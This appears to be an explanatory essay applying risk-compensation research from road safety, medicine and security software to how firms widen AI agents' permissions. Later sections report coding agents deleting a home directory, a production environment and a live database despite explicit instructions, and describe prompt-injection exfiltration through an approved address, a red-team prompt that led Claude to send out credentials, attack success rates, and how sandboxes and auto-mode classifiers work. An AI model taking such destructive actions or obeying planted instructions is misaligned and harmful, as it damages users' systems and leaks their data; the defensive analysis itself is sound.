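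The laws also saved fewer lives than the government had forecast. It expected that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 5,536 lives a year, whereas Cohen and Einav expected between 1,500 and 3,000. They attribute the gap to the government's use of belt rates among drivers in fatal accidents instead of drivers on the road, though it could easily be mistaken for risk compensation. Cautious people are also more likely to obey a belt law, and they had less to gain from it. Similarly, if a firm's agent incidents fall less than its supplier's tests suggested, staff may have loosened permissions, or the careful teams may have installed the defence first.

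In another version of their analysis, Cohen and Einav found that the stricter kind of law was associated with almost 9% more deaths among people outside cars, a result that bothered them and that they left unexplained. Anderson, Liang and Sabia reproduced the study in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022) and added 22 years of data, during which 21 states moved to the stricter law. The increase was no longer statistically significant over the longer period, and most of their estimates show no effect on deaths outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, moving to the stricter law was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions, which they call consistent with risk compensation.

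Strict laws reduced occupant deaths by about 5% in their first year and by between 8% and 9% after four years or more. Philip Trammell warns that an early study can miss a slow response, but if drivers had gradually offset the benefit by taking more risks, the reduction would have shrunk over time.

### Why crash tests can't settle it

Statewide death counts are a crude tool, and in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) argue that the more detailed methods are worse. Write the risk of dying on a trip as

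$$P(\text{death}) = P(\text{crash}) \times P(\text{death} \mid \text{crash})$$

Crash tests measure the risk of dying once a crash happens, and they put the reduction from seat belts at 45%. Police reports come from real roads but cover only trips that ended in a crash, so they too are informative only about that risk. Compensation changes how often people crash. If belts made people crash more often, a study of who survived each crash would not show it.

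Statewide totals include both factors, but researchers can draw causal conclusions from them only when a change such as a new law takes effect in different places at different times. Researchers therefore can't use these totals to answer many useful questions.

Maheshri and Winston's judgement of the field, which they call stringent, discounts much of the evidence that safety devices work as well as advertised, but it does not show that drivers cancel out the benefits by taking more risks. In 2006, however, they and Fred Mannering found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefit of early airbags and anti-lock brakes.

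For AI agents, prompt-injection benchmarks are like crash tests, and incident logs are like police reports. Neither measures how much people expand an agent's permissions.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the car stays steerable and usually stops sooner. They are a good case for studying compensation because drivers know when their cars have them. But comparing cars with and without them can mislead. German insurers found that cars with anti-lock brakes crashed more often than similar cars without them, possibly because riskier drivers had chosen to buy them.

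A trial with Munich taxi drivers avoided this problem by assigning the brakes at random. *Improved Safety Through Improved Technical Measures*, a report on the trial, started from risk homeostasis, the theory that people adjust their behaviour to keep their risk at a fixed level, which predicted that the brakes would not reduce accidents. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter by the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans, reports that some kinds of crash became rarer and others more common, with no overall change. Drivers with the new brakes seem to have reduced their care on snow and ice by more than the brakes justified.

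The offset was 100% in the number of crashes but smaller in harm, because the extra crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented. Evans therefore classes the result as a partial offset. A count of agent incidents could mislead in the same way if a sandbox lets people run more commands whose failures do little harm.

Evans compares cases by the ratio of actual to expected improvement:

$$\Delta S_{\text{actual}} = (1 + f)\,\Delta S_{\text{expected}}$$

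Here $\Delta S_{\text{expected}}$ is the gain if nobody changes their behaviour, and $f$ measures the response. An $f$ of zero means no response, −1 a full offset, and anything below −1 a backfire. A positive $f$ means people became more careful. The offset is simply $-f$. His review includes these cases:

| Change | Who responded, and how | Share of the gain given back |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory seat belts | Drivers barely changed how they drove | About none; $f$ between −0.1 and 0.2 |
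| Studded tyres in Sweden | Drivers took a curve faster | Part; they were still less likely to skid |
| A car with quicker acceleration, on a closed road | Drivers pulled out in front of oncoming cars with 0.37 seconds less to spare, when the car had gained them 0.50 | About 74% |
| Painted pedestrian crossings | Pedestrians apparently crossed with more confidence | More than all |

In the crossings study, cars hit 177 pedestrians over five years at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. Painted crossings had more users, but the rate per pedestrian was still about twice as high. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. However, the study did not assign pedestrians to crossings at random, so slower or less able walkers may have preferred the painted ones. If Evans is right, the pedestrians who changed their behavior were also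 the ones who were hurt. A firm that gives an agent access to its mailboxes because the product is labeled "sandboxed" would be relying on the label in the same way.

People also become more careful when an activity seems more dangerous. In 1967 Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right. According to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal, and after two years deaths were back at their old level.

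American experience with anti-lock brakes first seemed to repeat the Munich result. NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, reported that a rise in single-vehicle crashes almost completely offset the brakes' advantage. Earlier test-track studies supported the obvious explanation, that drivers with the brakes drove faster. But when NHTSA watched drivers on real roads without their knowledge, it reported that those with anti-lock brakes did not drive faster, brake harder or accelerate faster than the others.

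A later NHTSA analysis found that the brakes raised fatal run-off-road crashes by 9% and cut fatal collisions with pedestrians by 13%. Total crashes, most of them nonfatal, fell by 6% for passenger cars. This reverses the pattern in Robertson's account of Peltzman, since people outside the car became safer and some people inside it became less safe. The increase in run-off-road crashes may not be compensation, because a car that stays steerable during a panic stop can be steered off the road even if the driver's attitude to risk hasn't changed. Crash totals can show that a safety gain was smaller than expected, but finding out why requires observing drivers.

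### Racing drivers

Racing data lacks much of the noise in ordinary traffic data. Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007) that in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, he could compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer. These drivers also have an unusually strong reason to use added safety to go faster, so Trammell expected them to compensate for safer cars more than ordinary motorists do.

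In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found strong support for compensation, though the effect was less dramatic than the newspaper headline. Building Speed, which covers the paper's data from 1972 to 1993, quotes the estimate that a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving. If injuries rise in step with reckless driving, it offset a little under a fifth of the safety gain, and $\varepsilon$, the elasticity of exposure, is about 0.2. Total injuries still fell. Five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, also had more accidents as their cars got safer.

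That estimate averages over two decades of gradual improvement. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied one abrupt change, the introduction of the HANS device, a restraint that keeps a driver's head from whipping forward in a crash. NASCAR made it mandatory in 2001, according to its *A legacy of safety*. Pope and Tollison found more accidents on the track afterwards, and more danger to spectators and pit crews. Drivers adapted to the device, which protected them but not the people near the track. Customers are in the same position when a firm gives its agent access to their records because the agent's sandbox has improved.

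Other events around the same time make the study's result harder to interpret. Dale Earnhardt died in the Daytona 500 that same year, which might have made drivers more cautious for a while. In 2002, tracks began replacing concrete walls with energy-absorbing barriers, which gave drivers another reason to take chances. The increase in accidents may therefore reflect a response to several protections, not just the HANS device.

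The estimated offset is larger in Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, a full offset. Drivers responded more strongly when the analysis considered only changes in the chance of dying once an accident had happened. A sandbox mostly offers similar protection, by limiting the harm after something goes wrong. If agent users behaved like racing drivers, better containment would lead to looser permissions more readily than better injection resistance would. However, one study of racing from 1963 to 1973 is weak evidence for that prediction.

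### When the car takes over part of the driving

Partial automation changes how a driver can offset a gain in safety. If the car holds its own speed and distance, the driver has less reason to go faster and more opportunity to look away. NHTSA's road observers recorded speed, acceleration, steering, the gap to the car ahead, lane changes and passing. Those measures would not detect a driver who read a phone while keeping all of them steady, and none of the studies above measured attention directly.

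This is similar to a person leaving an agent's permissions unchanged but checking its work less. A record of settings would not show the change, and either approval fatigue or confidence in the system could cause it.

Cameras inside cars can record where drivers look, but Maheshri and Winston object that people behave differently when they know someone is watching, and that the most dangerous drivers are unlikely to volunteer for constant monitoring. Random assignment would not fully answer either objection, because everyone in the trial would still know about the camera. A firm that studies how closely its staff check an agent's work will have the same problem if staff know about the study.

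Reduced attention need not cancel the safety benefit. Maheshri and Winston cite their own 2025 work with Yu as credible evidence that even low levels of automated safety technology reduce accidents and deaths. They expect compensation to matter less as automation advances, because the system, not the driver, will decide how fast to go and how much room to leave. People will still choose where and when to travel, so they may make more trips in snow if their car drives well in it.

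## What people did with helmets, preventive medicine and security software

The Munich trial assigned safer cars to drivers at random, but researchers can rarely do that. Helmets, pills and masks are easier to hand out, so studies of them can sometimes separate the effect of a protection from the traits of the people who choose it. Security software is the closest precedent for AI agents because its users also decide which programs to run and what those programs can access, but they have nearly always chosen their own protection.

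### Bicycle helmets

Opponents of compulsory bicycle helmets argue that riders who feel protected take more chances. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, tested a version of this idea without any cycling. They told 80 volunteers that they were taking part in an eye-tracking study, and randomly gave each one a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap with a fake eye tracker attached. Each volunteer then inflated 30 balloons on a computer screen by pressing a button. Each press earned pretend money, but if the balloon burst, the volunteer lost that round's earnings. On balloons that did not burst, helmet wearers pressed 40 times on average and cap wearers 31. Helmet wearers also scored higher on a questionnaire about thrill seeking.

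A helmet can't protect anyone from a bursting balloon, but Gamble and Walker suggest that wearing one brought ideas of safety to mind and so raised people's appetite for risk in general. A sandbox with the same effect could make a firm less careful about an agent's access to email, which the sandbox doesn't protect, but one small experiment with pretend money is weak evidence for that.

Nor was the extra risk foolish. If a balloon is equally likely to burst at any press from 1 to 128, a player who plans to stop after $n$ presses can expect to win

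$$n \times \frac{128 - n}{128}$$

which is highest at 64 presses. Both groups stopped well short of that, so the helmet wearers probably won more, about 28 units a balloon against 24.

Most studies of actual cyclists do not support risk compensation. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies, of which eighteen gave no support to risk compensation, three had mixed results and two supported it. Both supportive studies came from the same laboratory. One was the balloon experiment. In the other, from 2007, Walker rode with and without a helmet and found that drivers left him less room when he wore it. Olivier and Walter (2013) re-analysed his data in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* and found that the difference disappeared when they counted only whether a car had passed within a metre.

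The evidence against risk compensation is weaker than the tally makes it look. Most of the studies compare people who wear helmets with people who don't, and in ten of them the wearers behaved more safely. But careful cyclists are more likely to wear helmets, so these comparisons can hide any effect of the helmet itself on how people ride.

Only three studies, all Norwegian, observed the same riders with and without a helmet. In one, 35 cyclists rode 0.4 km downhill in Oslo. Those who normally wore a helmet went more slowly without it, while the others showed no difference. The experimenters called this risk compensation. Esmaeilikia and colleagues disagreed, because they use the term only when someone who doesn't usually wear a helmet takes more risks with one on.

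Their definition is too narrow for a firm judging a sandbox. If staff who are used to a sandbox tighten permissions when it fails, their permissions depend on the protection, whether the researcher observes it being added or removed. However, in the latest Norwegian experiment, occasional wearers had time to get used to a helmet and still did not slow down when they took it off. The habitual wearers may have needed years to develop their response, or they may have felt uneasy without familiar equipment.

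Helmets look unlikely to backfire, even if cyclists who wear them take more risks. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention* reports that adjusting crash data for a hypothetical effect of this kind barely changed the estimated benefit of helmets.

### Pills and masks

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is a drug that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. Doctors worried that users would stop using condoms, which also protect against syphilis, gonorrhoea and chlamydia. PrEP does not protect against those infections, so a rise in them among PrEP users would suggest that their behaviour had changed. Pedestrian deaths served the same purpose in the seat-belt studies.

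*Efficacy and Safety of Oral TDF-Based Pre-exposure Prophylaxis*, a review covering 14 studies of men who have sex with men, found that users' risk of HIV infection was about a quarter of non-users' risk. If that were the effect with behaviour unchanged, exposure would have to rise about fourfold to cancel it. The reviewers could not pool the results on sexual behaviour because the studies measured it in such different ways.

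The early trials provided little evidence about how the drug affected condom use. As *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* points out, participants did not know whether they had the drug or a placebo, or whether the drug worked, so they had little reason to change their behaviour. Researchers on one of these trials, iPrEx, tried to get round this by asking participants which they thought they were taking. According to *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial*, those who believed they had the drug did not increase receptive anal sex without a condom. The risk ratio was 0.9, with a margin of error from 0.6 to 1.4, which leaves room for a moderate increase. The two groups also differed from the start, as those who believed they had the drug had reported more partners before the trial began.

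An English trial, *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*, tested the worry more directly by giving PrEP to 275 men immediately and planning to give it to another 269 a year later. In October 2014 the steering committee recommended offering PrEP to the second group without further delay because there was enough early evidence that it was effective. The men knew which group they were in, so that result already included the effect of any extra risks they took because they were on PrEP.

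Condom use can also rise after people start PrEP. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation Following PrEP Initiation* followed heterosexual couples in Kenya and Uganda in which one partner had HIV. Among HIV-negative men who started PrEP, condomless sex with that partner fell by 37% in the first month. But the decreases were small among participants who had known about their partner's infection for at least three months, so having recently learned of the infection probably explains much of the fall.

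*Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau, 2020) cites pooled trial results for sexually transmitted infections other than HIV. PrEP users had 1.08 times the risk of syphilis, 1.07 times the risk of gonorrhoea and 0.97 times the risk of chlamydia, and none of these differed significantly from 1. An earlier review of observational studies had reported risk compensation, but Mantzari and colleagues give more weight to the randomised trials because they are less open to bias. Randomised trials usually do deserve more weight, but some of the pooled trials used placebos, so their participants did not know whether they were taking PrEP and could not respond to that knowledge. Observational studies of people who know they have PrEP are more open to bias, but they can include that response.

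Early in the covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization warned that unnecessary use of medical masks could create a false sense of security and lead people to neglect hand washing. Mantzari and colleagues found six randomised trials of masks that also recorded hand washing, covering 2,042 households, student residences and tents of pilgrims to Mecca. Mask wearers did not wash their hands less in any of the trials, and in two they reported washing more. In three of the trials, participants received soap or sanitiser along with the masks, which would have hidden some neglect, and none of the six was designed to test whether people take more risks when they feel protected. None of the 22 reviews of masks that Mantzari and colleagues examined included evidence on whether wearers kept their distance from others.

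Mantzari and colleagues argue that the theory of risk compensation should be abandoned, because people use it to delay measures that work and this does more damage than the behaviour itself. They accept that some individuals compensate, and that this may weaken a measure's benefit, but they reject the claim that it cancels or reverses the benefit across a population. The evidence supports them on that point, which is a good reason not to withhold a better sandbox for fear that users will become careless. The evidence is much weaker for ruling out an offset of 10% or 20%.

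### Security software

*It's All About The Benjamins* (Christin, Egelman and colleagues, 2011) tested how little money it takes to get people to run a program they know nothing about. In September 2010 the researchers posted a job on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, with an offer to "get paid to do nothing". Workers had to download a Windows program and leave it running for an hour. A consent form described the job as research, but nothing else tied the program to a university, and a criminal could have copied the form. The program only ran a timer and reported a few facts about the computer, including which other programs were running. The researchers raised the pay each week.

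| Pay | People who viewed the job | People who ran the program | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | 291 | 64 | 22% |
| $0.05 | 272 | 60 | 22% |
| $0.10 | 363 | 73 | 20% |
| $0.50 | 823 | 294 | 36% |
| $1.00 | 1,105 | 474 | 43% |

Half the downloads requested administrator rights, which triggers a warning and an approval prompt in Windows Vista and later versions. The warning closely resembles an agent's permission prompt, but it had no detectable effect on whether people ran the program, even though approval gave the program full control of the computer. Some users may have turned the warnings off, and those on Windows XP never saw one.

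Higher pay attracted more careful people, but they still ran the program. Workers paid 50 cents or a dollar rated such programs as more dangerous than workers paid 10 cents or less did, and about 70% of them had an up-to-date copy of Windows, compared with 54% of the lower-paid workers.

Christin and colleagues also noticed that 17.6% of the 766 computers with security software had malware, compared with 11.6% of the 199 without. They suggest that people may take more risks because they trust the software to protect them, and they cite Peltzman's theory. Other explanations fit as well:

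- People may have installed the software because of an earlier infection.
- The researchers counted anything that looked like security software, and they thought it likely that some of it was malware in disguise. Infected computers often carry several kinds of malware, so this mistake could produce the correlation by itself.
- Everyone in the comparison had just run an unknown program for money, so it left out the most cautious people, with or without security software.

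The workers' forum discussions are more informative. Workers rated the job as legitimate because it paid on time and their antivirus software had not raised an alert. Antivirus software generally looks for known malware, and it may not flag a new program to which the user has given full rights. The workers treated the lack of alerts as evidence about a danger the software could not detect. A firm could make the same mistake if it concluded, after a month without incidents from a sandboxed agent, that the agent was safe to connect to staff mailboxes.

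In *Risk Compensation in Home-User Computer Security Behavior* (2016), Pearman, Kumar and colleagues examined whether people with antivirus software are less careful in other ways. They monitored more than 200 Windows users for over a year and surveyed 249 people. Those with antivirus software were more likely to have switched off Windows updates and to put off updating other software, but neither difference was statistically significant. The only significant difference was that they were more likely to have had viruses in the past. One participant liked to "poke around on the Internet" and needed something to clean up afterwards. The software may have encouraged this behavior, which would be risk compensation, or the participant may have installed it because they already browsed this way.

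*Does Online Piracy make Computers Insecure?* (Telang, 2018) found that visitors to piracy sites were less likely to have antivirus software, even though doubling the time spent on such sites was associated with 20% more malware files. People who are careless in one way seem to be careless in others, as was the case among cyclists. That would tend to make protected computers look safer than they would under random assignment, so some compensation may have occurred even when a study finds no difference between protected and unprotected computers.

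The strongest sign of compensation comes from *The Case against Commercial Antivirus Software* (Jardine, 2020), a survey of 1,072 people. Users of commercial antivirus software were more likely than non-users to report a security incident in the past year. Jardine tried to correct for people buying the software after an attack and for the software alerting users to attacks they would otherwise have missed. Among non-users, people who saw certain email habits as riskier reported somewhat fewer incidents. This pattern did not appear among commercial users, which may mean they relied on the software to protect them.

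The gap shrank by about seven percentage points for each year of use and was no longer detectable after five years. Trammell expected people to respond slowly, but Jardine's results suggest that new users may respond too strongly at first and then learn. If agent users do the same, the riskiest period is the first few months after a new defence arrives. However, Jardine surveyed people who had owned the software for different lengths of time instead of following the same people over time, so the long-term users may have been more careful to begin with.

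In an experiment on cyber insurance, insured participants kept up their security practices or improved them. Gómez, Branley-Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Cyberinsurance adoption strategies and security of online behaviour*, had 4,800 people in four countries buy security measures and insurance and then complete an online task. *Developing and Validating a Behavioural Model of Cyberinsurance Adoption* (2021) describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Participants received virtual coins that they could exchange for euros, and a simulated attack reduced their payout. The researchers scored participants as they registered for a conference, based on password strength, whether they logged out, whether they opened the privacy policy and how much optional personal information they gave.

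The response to the security measures is a better test of risk compensation than the response to insurance, which tests for moral hazard. People who bought the advanced security measures behaved more safely. But the researchers randomised prices and the description of the threat, not the protection itself, so cautious participants could have both bought more protection and chosen better passwords. Participants also had little to gain from carelessness, because it saved them only a little effort.

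None of these studies tested a sandbox, and none gave protection at random to people doing their own work.

### When people gave back a large share

Four features help explain why the offset was large in some cases and negligible in others: whether people noticed the protection, whether they could easily change their behaviour, how much they gained from taking more risk, and whether other people bore the harm. The table shows grades for six cases on the first three.

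| Protection | Noticeable | Easy to respond | Gain from more risk | Share of the safety gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula One safety changes, 1963–1973 | yes | yes | large | all |
| Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis | yes | yes | moderate | all, counted in crashes; less in harm |
| Safer NASCAR cars | yes | yes | large | a little under a fifth |
| Seat-belt laws | yes | yes | small | about 13%, possibly none |
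| Bicycle helmets | yes | yes | small | little or none |
| PrEP in placebo trials | no | yes | moderate | none found |

These grades are rough and easy to adjust to fit known outcomes. NASCAR also shows that a large gain from risk does not guarantee a large offset.

Gamble and Walker quote a rule from the traffic-safety literature: "If I don't know it's there, I won't compensate for a safety measure". Users notice a sandbox because the agent asks them to approve fewer commands. Resistance to prompt injection is much harder to notice, because a model that ignores a hidden instruction looks the same as one that never met any. Users learn about it from announcements, test scores or a long run without incidents. This is another reason, besides the Formula One result, to expect users to loosen permissions more in response to containment than to injection resistance, unless the supplier advertises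 the resistance heavily.

**Ease of changing behaviour.** Behaviour is easier to change with agents than in any case in the table. A user can answer one permission prompt with "don't ask again" and never revisit the decision, whereas a driver chooses a speed on every trip. Companies can make loosening permissions harder by letting only administrators connect mailboxes or databases.

People seem to take more risk when they gain more from it. The clearest evidence is the Mechanical Turk experiment, where the share of people who ran the program doubled when the pay rose from 10 cents to a dollar. A commuter who rides harder because of a helmet arrives only slightly earlier. People can gain much more by giving agents riskier permissions, though the gain is larger for answering customers' mail than for rerunning tests.

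**Harm to others.** The evidence is weakest for this condition. Spectators and pit crews faced more danger after NASCAR introduced its head restraint, but the Formula One drivers offset their whole safety gain even though they were risking their own lives. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) argues that computer users are rational to ignore security advice because their own losses from online crime are generally small compared with the trouble of following it. That explains why people take little care with or without a new protection, but it doesn't show that they respond more strongly when the protection improves.

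Agents meet this condition only for some permissions. A bad command in a project folder mostly hurts the firm that ran it, but a leaked mailbox also hurts the customers who wrote to it.

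## Finding out what a defence covers

A firm widening an agent's permissions because of a new defence needs a list of the harms that defence reduces. A simple way to make one is a coverage table, with a row for each kind of harm and a column for each kind of defence. Each cell records how that defence would stop that harm and how reliably.

Each row is one term in the sum $R = \sum_i E_i \times p_i \times h_i$. If a defence's cell in a row is empty, any exposure the firm adds in that row raises total risk.

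### Building the table

Many of the rows come from past incidents. @IT, a Japanese technology site, describes several. In one, a user asked Claude Code to tidy the packages in an old repository, and the agent ran a delete command that covered the user's whole home directory. In another, an Amazon engineer wanted a minor bug fixed in a cost-reporting tool. Amazon's coding agent Kiro, which had an operator's rights, deleted the production environment to rebuild it, and the tool went down for 13 hours in one Chinese region. Replit's agent wiped a live database during a freeze on code changes, although its user had told it eleven times not to change anything.

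None of these cases involved an attacker. Attacks add other rows to the table, because attackers want to send data somewhere, want to use an account the agent can reach, or can persuade a user to paste in the attacker's instructions.

The table below covers the software firm from earlier sections. Its coding agent runs in a sandbox on a developer's machine, can connect only to approved internet addresses, and has access to staff mailboxes. The agent runs in auto mode, in which a classifier reviews its actions instead of the user.

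| Harm | Containment | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the host machine, outside the shared folder | Strong, while the boundary holds and nobody grants an exception | Partial |
| Damage inside the shared folder | Weak, because the agent has to write there | Weak, because auto mode doesn't review edits there |
| Data sent to a blocked destination | Strong | Partial |
| Data sent to an allowed destination | None, if the filter checks only the address | Partial |
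| Misuse of a connected account | None from the sandbox; only the account's own limits apply | Partial |
| Instructions relayed by a deceived user | Depends on which of the harms above they lead to | Weak |
| Unrequested overreach | Limits where it can happen, not whether it happens | Partial, and worse on vague tasks |

"Strong" means the limit works whatever the model tries to do. "Partial" means the defence makes the harm less likely but still possible. Deceived users and overreach can cause any of the other harms, but they need their own rows because a model that ignores strangers' hidden instructions may still be vulnerable to both. A firm filling in its own table should also write "untested" where it has no evidence.

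### Three containment designs

Anthropic uses a different kind of containment for each of its three main agent products, and each leaves something different within reach.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers. The files disappear when the session ends, and the agent can't reach the user's computer. If the container failed, the damage would be to Anthropic's systems or other customers. This keeps the user's computer about as safe as it can be, but the agent can't do much for the user without a lasting workspace. It can still use any outside accounts the user has connected.

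Claude Code runs on the developer's machine, where the operating system enforces the sandbox. Programs inside it can read files, but they can write only in the project folder and can't connect to the network unless someone allows it. They can therefore damage the project folder, and the agent may be able to read secrets stored elsewhere on the machine unless someone blocks that too. A process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. A tired user's approval or a persuasive planted instruction can lead that process to run a command without the sandbox.

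Claude Cowork is for office workers, whom Anthropic does not expect to judge shell commands. It runs the agent's code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The only parts of the real computer shared with the virtual machine are a folder the user picks and Claude's settings folder. Passwords stay outside. The original version had no way to grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's control program out of the virtual machine, because the whole product had become unusable when the virtual machine failed to start, but the code the agent writes still runs inside. The shared folder remains exposed, though an administrator can make it read-only or forbid deletion. Connectors, the add-ons that link an agent to mail, databases and other services, are also outside this protection, and those installed locally run on the real computer.

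Anthropic also had not foreseen that companies' security-monitoring software would be unable to inspect the virtual machine. Administrators now have to retrieve logs after the event. A firm that switches from a sandbox to a virtual machine may strengthen one cell and weaken the monitoring it relies on for others.

Even a "strong" entry depends on when the boundary takes effect. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code from a downloaded project run before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed them by delaying that code until the user agrees.

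The company building the containment has an interest in how it looks, so a second opinion is useful. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls that its red team, the staff who attack its own systems to test them, considers mandatory against prompt injection:

- **Block network connections except to known-good addresses.** This covers theft of data and remote control of the machine.
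- **Block writing outside the project folder.** Otherwise an attacker can leave behind code that the computer later runs by itself.
- **Block changes to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are.** Some of these files start programs that run outside the sandbox.

The third control matters when filling in the table because a change inside the shared folder can lead to damage on the host machine. NVIDIA wants a ban that the user cannot override by clicking "approve", and wants the operating system to enforce the limits. A check inside the agent's software can inspect a command before it starts, but not the other programs that the command launches.

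NVIDIA's guidance leaves out harm from an agent's inaccurate output, which NVIDIA treats as the user's responsibility. The list is therefore a guide to the rows on attackers, but not a complete defence against an agent that misjudges a task.

### Leaks through approved routes

A filter that blocks unapproved addresses does not prevent leaks through approved ones. An outside researcher showed Anthropic a leak of this kind in Cowork. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's own service to work, so that address was on the approved list. A malicious file in the user's folder led Claude to upload other files from the folder to an attacker's account on the same service, and the filter let them through because the address was approved. Anthropic's verdict is that the sandbox "worked perfectly", even though the data got out.

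Anthropic now allows only requests that belong to the user's own session. It also draws the wider lesson that approving an address permits everything anyone can do there, including things the firm never had in mind. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) finds the same point in Anthropic's guidance for agents it hosts, where permission to connect applies to a destination and not to one expected operation.

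If the software firm approves a code-hosting site for downloading packages, it may also have allowed the agent to publish there. Whoever fills in the table should list what an agent could do at each approved address (upload, publish, send messages, spend money) and enter each action in its row.

Connectors work the same way. The firm opens staff mailboxes so that the agent can read bug reports, but the same access also covers invoices, contracts and password-reset messages, and may let the agent send mail. A narrower account would help, such as one that can read only a single folder and can't send mail. Anthropic also warns that a connector hosted by someone else can change its behaviour after the firm has approved it, so an entry that was right at installation can become wrong even if nobody at the firm changes a setting.

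### When the user passes on the instructions

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tested whether staff could be tricked into running an attack. The researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like ordinary collaboration, and the employee ran it. Along with routine steps, the prompt included instructions to collect login credentials and send them outside the company, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs.

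The 25 runs show that Claude had almost no resistance to this prompt, but they all repeated the same one, so 96% is not an estimate of how often such tricks succeed. Training against prompt injection teaches a model to follow the user over strangers, and here the user had typed the request. A benchmark of hidden instructions therefore doesn't test this case. Anthropic concludes that only containment would have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing connection and keeping the credentials out of reach. Its later auto mode might now stop the same prompt, because it puts sending secrets outside in a category that the classifier should never approve.

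### Why one success rate is not enough

As the figures for Claude Opus 4.7 showed, an attack success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

For Claude Opus 4.7, $p$ was roughly 0.1%, so the formula predicts 9.5% after 100 attempts. The reported figure was 5–6%, and rounding could explain much of the difference. The formula is less accurate for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder reports Gray Swan's figures for that model as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, while the formula predicts 38% after ten and 99% after 100. Some of the test scenarios were apparently easy to break and others hard, so an attacker who kept failing at a hard one gained little from trying again.

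The right figure depends on the row. An agent that reads only the firm's own code will encounter few planted instructions, so the single-attempt figure may be a fair guide. Anyone can write to a staff mailbox as often as they like, so the figure for a persistent attacker is the right one for the mailbox row.

Anthropic has since retired the benchmark behind the Opus 4.7 numbers because its models had come close to the best possible score. The system card for Claude Opus 5, a later model, uses a harder one built with Gray Swan, the UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and other developers. On it, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen against Opus 5, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The security writer Bruce Schneier comments in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that preventing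 prompt injection is impossible in general but that blocking specific cases is improving quickly. One of his readers disputed that prevention is impossible, at least for models built differently from today's. The public contest that preceded the benchmark gives some support to Schneier's claim that prevention is impossible in general. Dziemian reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026) that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and succeeded against every model.

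The choice of unit can distort an improvement even more than the number of attempts. Anthropic also tested its models on 40 coding scenarios with an automated attacker that had 200 attempts at each. These are the results with extended reasoning on and no extra safeguards:

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 7.03% | 0.56% | 12.6-fold |
| Scenarios broken at least once | 23 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 1.8-fold |

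A firm that looked only at attempts would conclude that Opus 5 was more than twelve times safer, but a determined attacker would still get into about a third of the scenarios. The firm would be overrating how much the new defence improves on the old one, which is the mistake that increases risk compensation most in Trammell's model. With Anthropic's probes scanning incoming text for hidden instructions, the attacker broke into 4 of the 40 scenarios.

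It's unclear whether these figures are too high or too low for a real firm. The attacker in the test practised on the same scenarios used for scoring, which real attackers can rarely do. But it practised against earlier models, and an attacker trained on Opus 5 might have done better.

Robustness in one setting also may not carry over to another. With no extra safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded on 0.45% of attempts in the coding test and 29.7% in Anthropic's browser test. The tests used different attackers and scenarios, so the ratio between the two rates means little, but a firm that used the coding figure to justify letting Mythos 5 browse the web would have greatly underestimated the risk.

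### How auto mode replaces permission prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks that take the place of the user's approval. A probe scans whatever the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to redirect it. Then, before the agent acts, the action goes through up to three stages:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that match a narrow rule set by the user. Auto mode suspends broad rules that would let the agent run any code it liked.
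2. Edits to files in the project folder go ahead, on the reasoning that the repository's history can undo them.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and connected tools, goes to the classifier.

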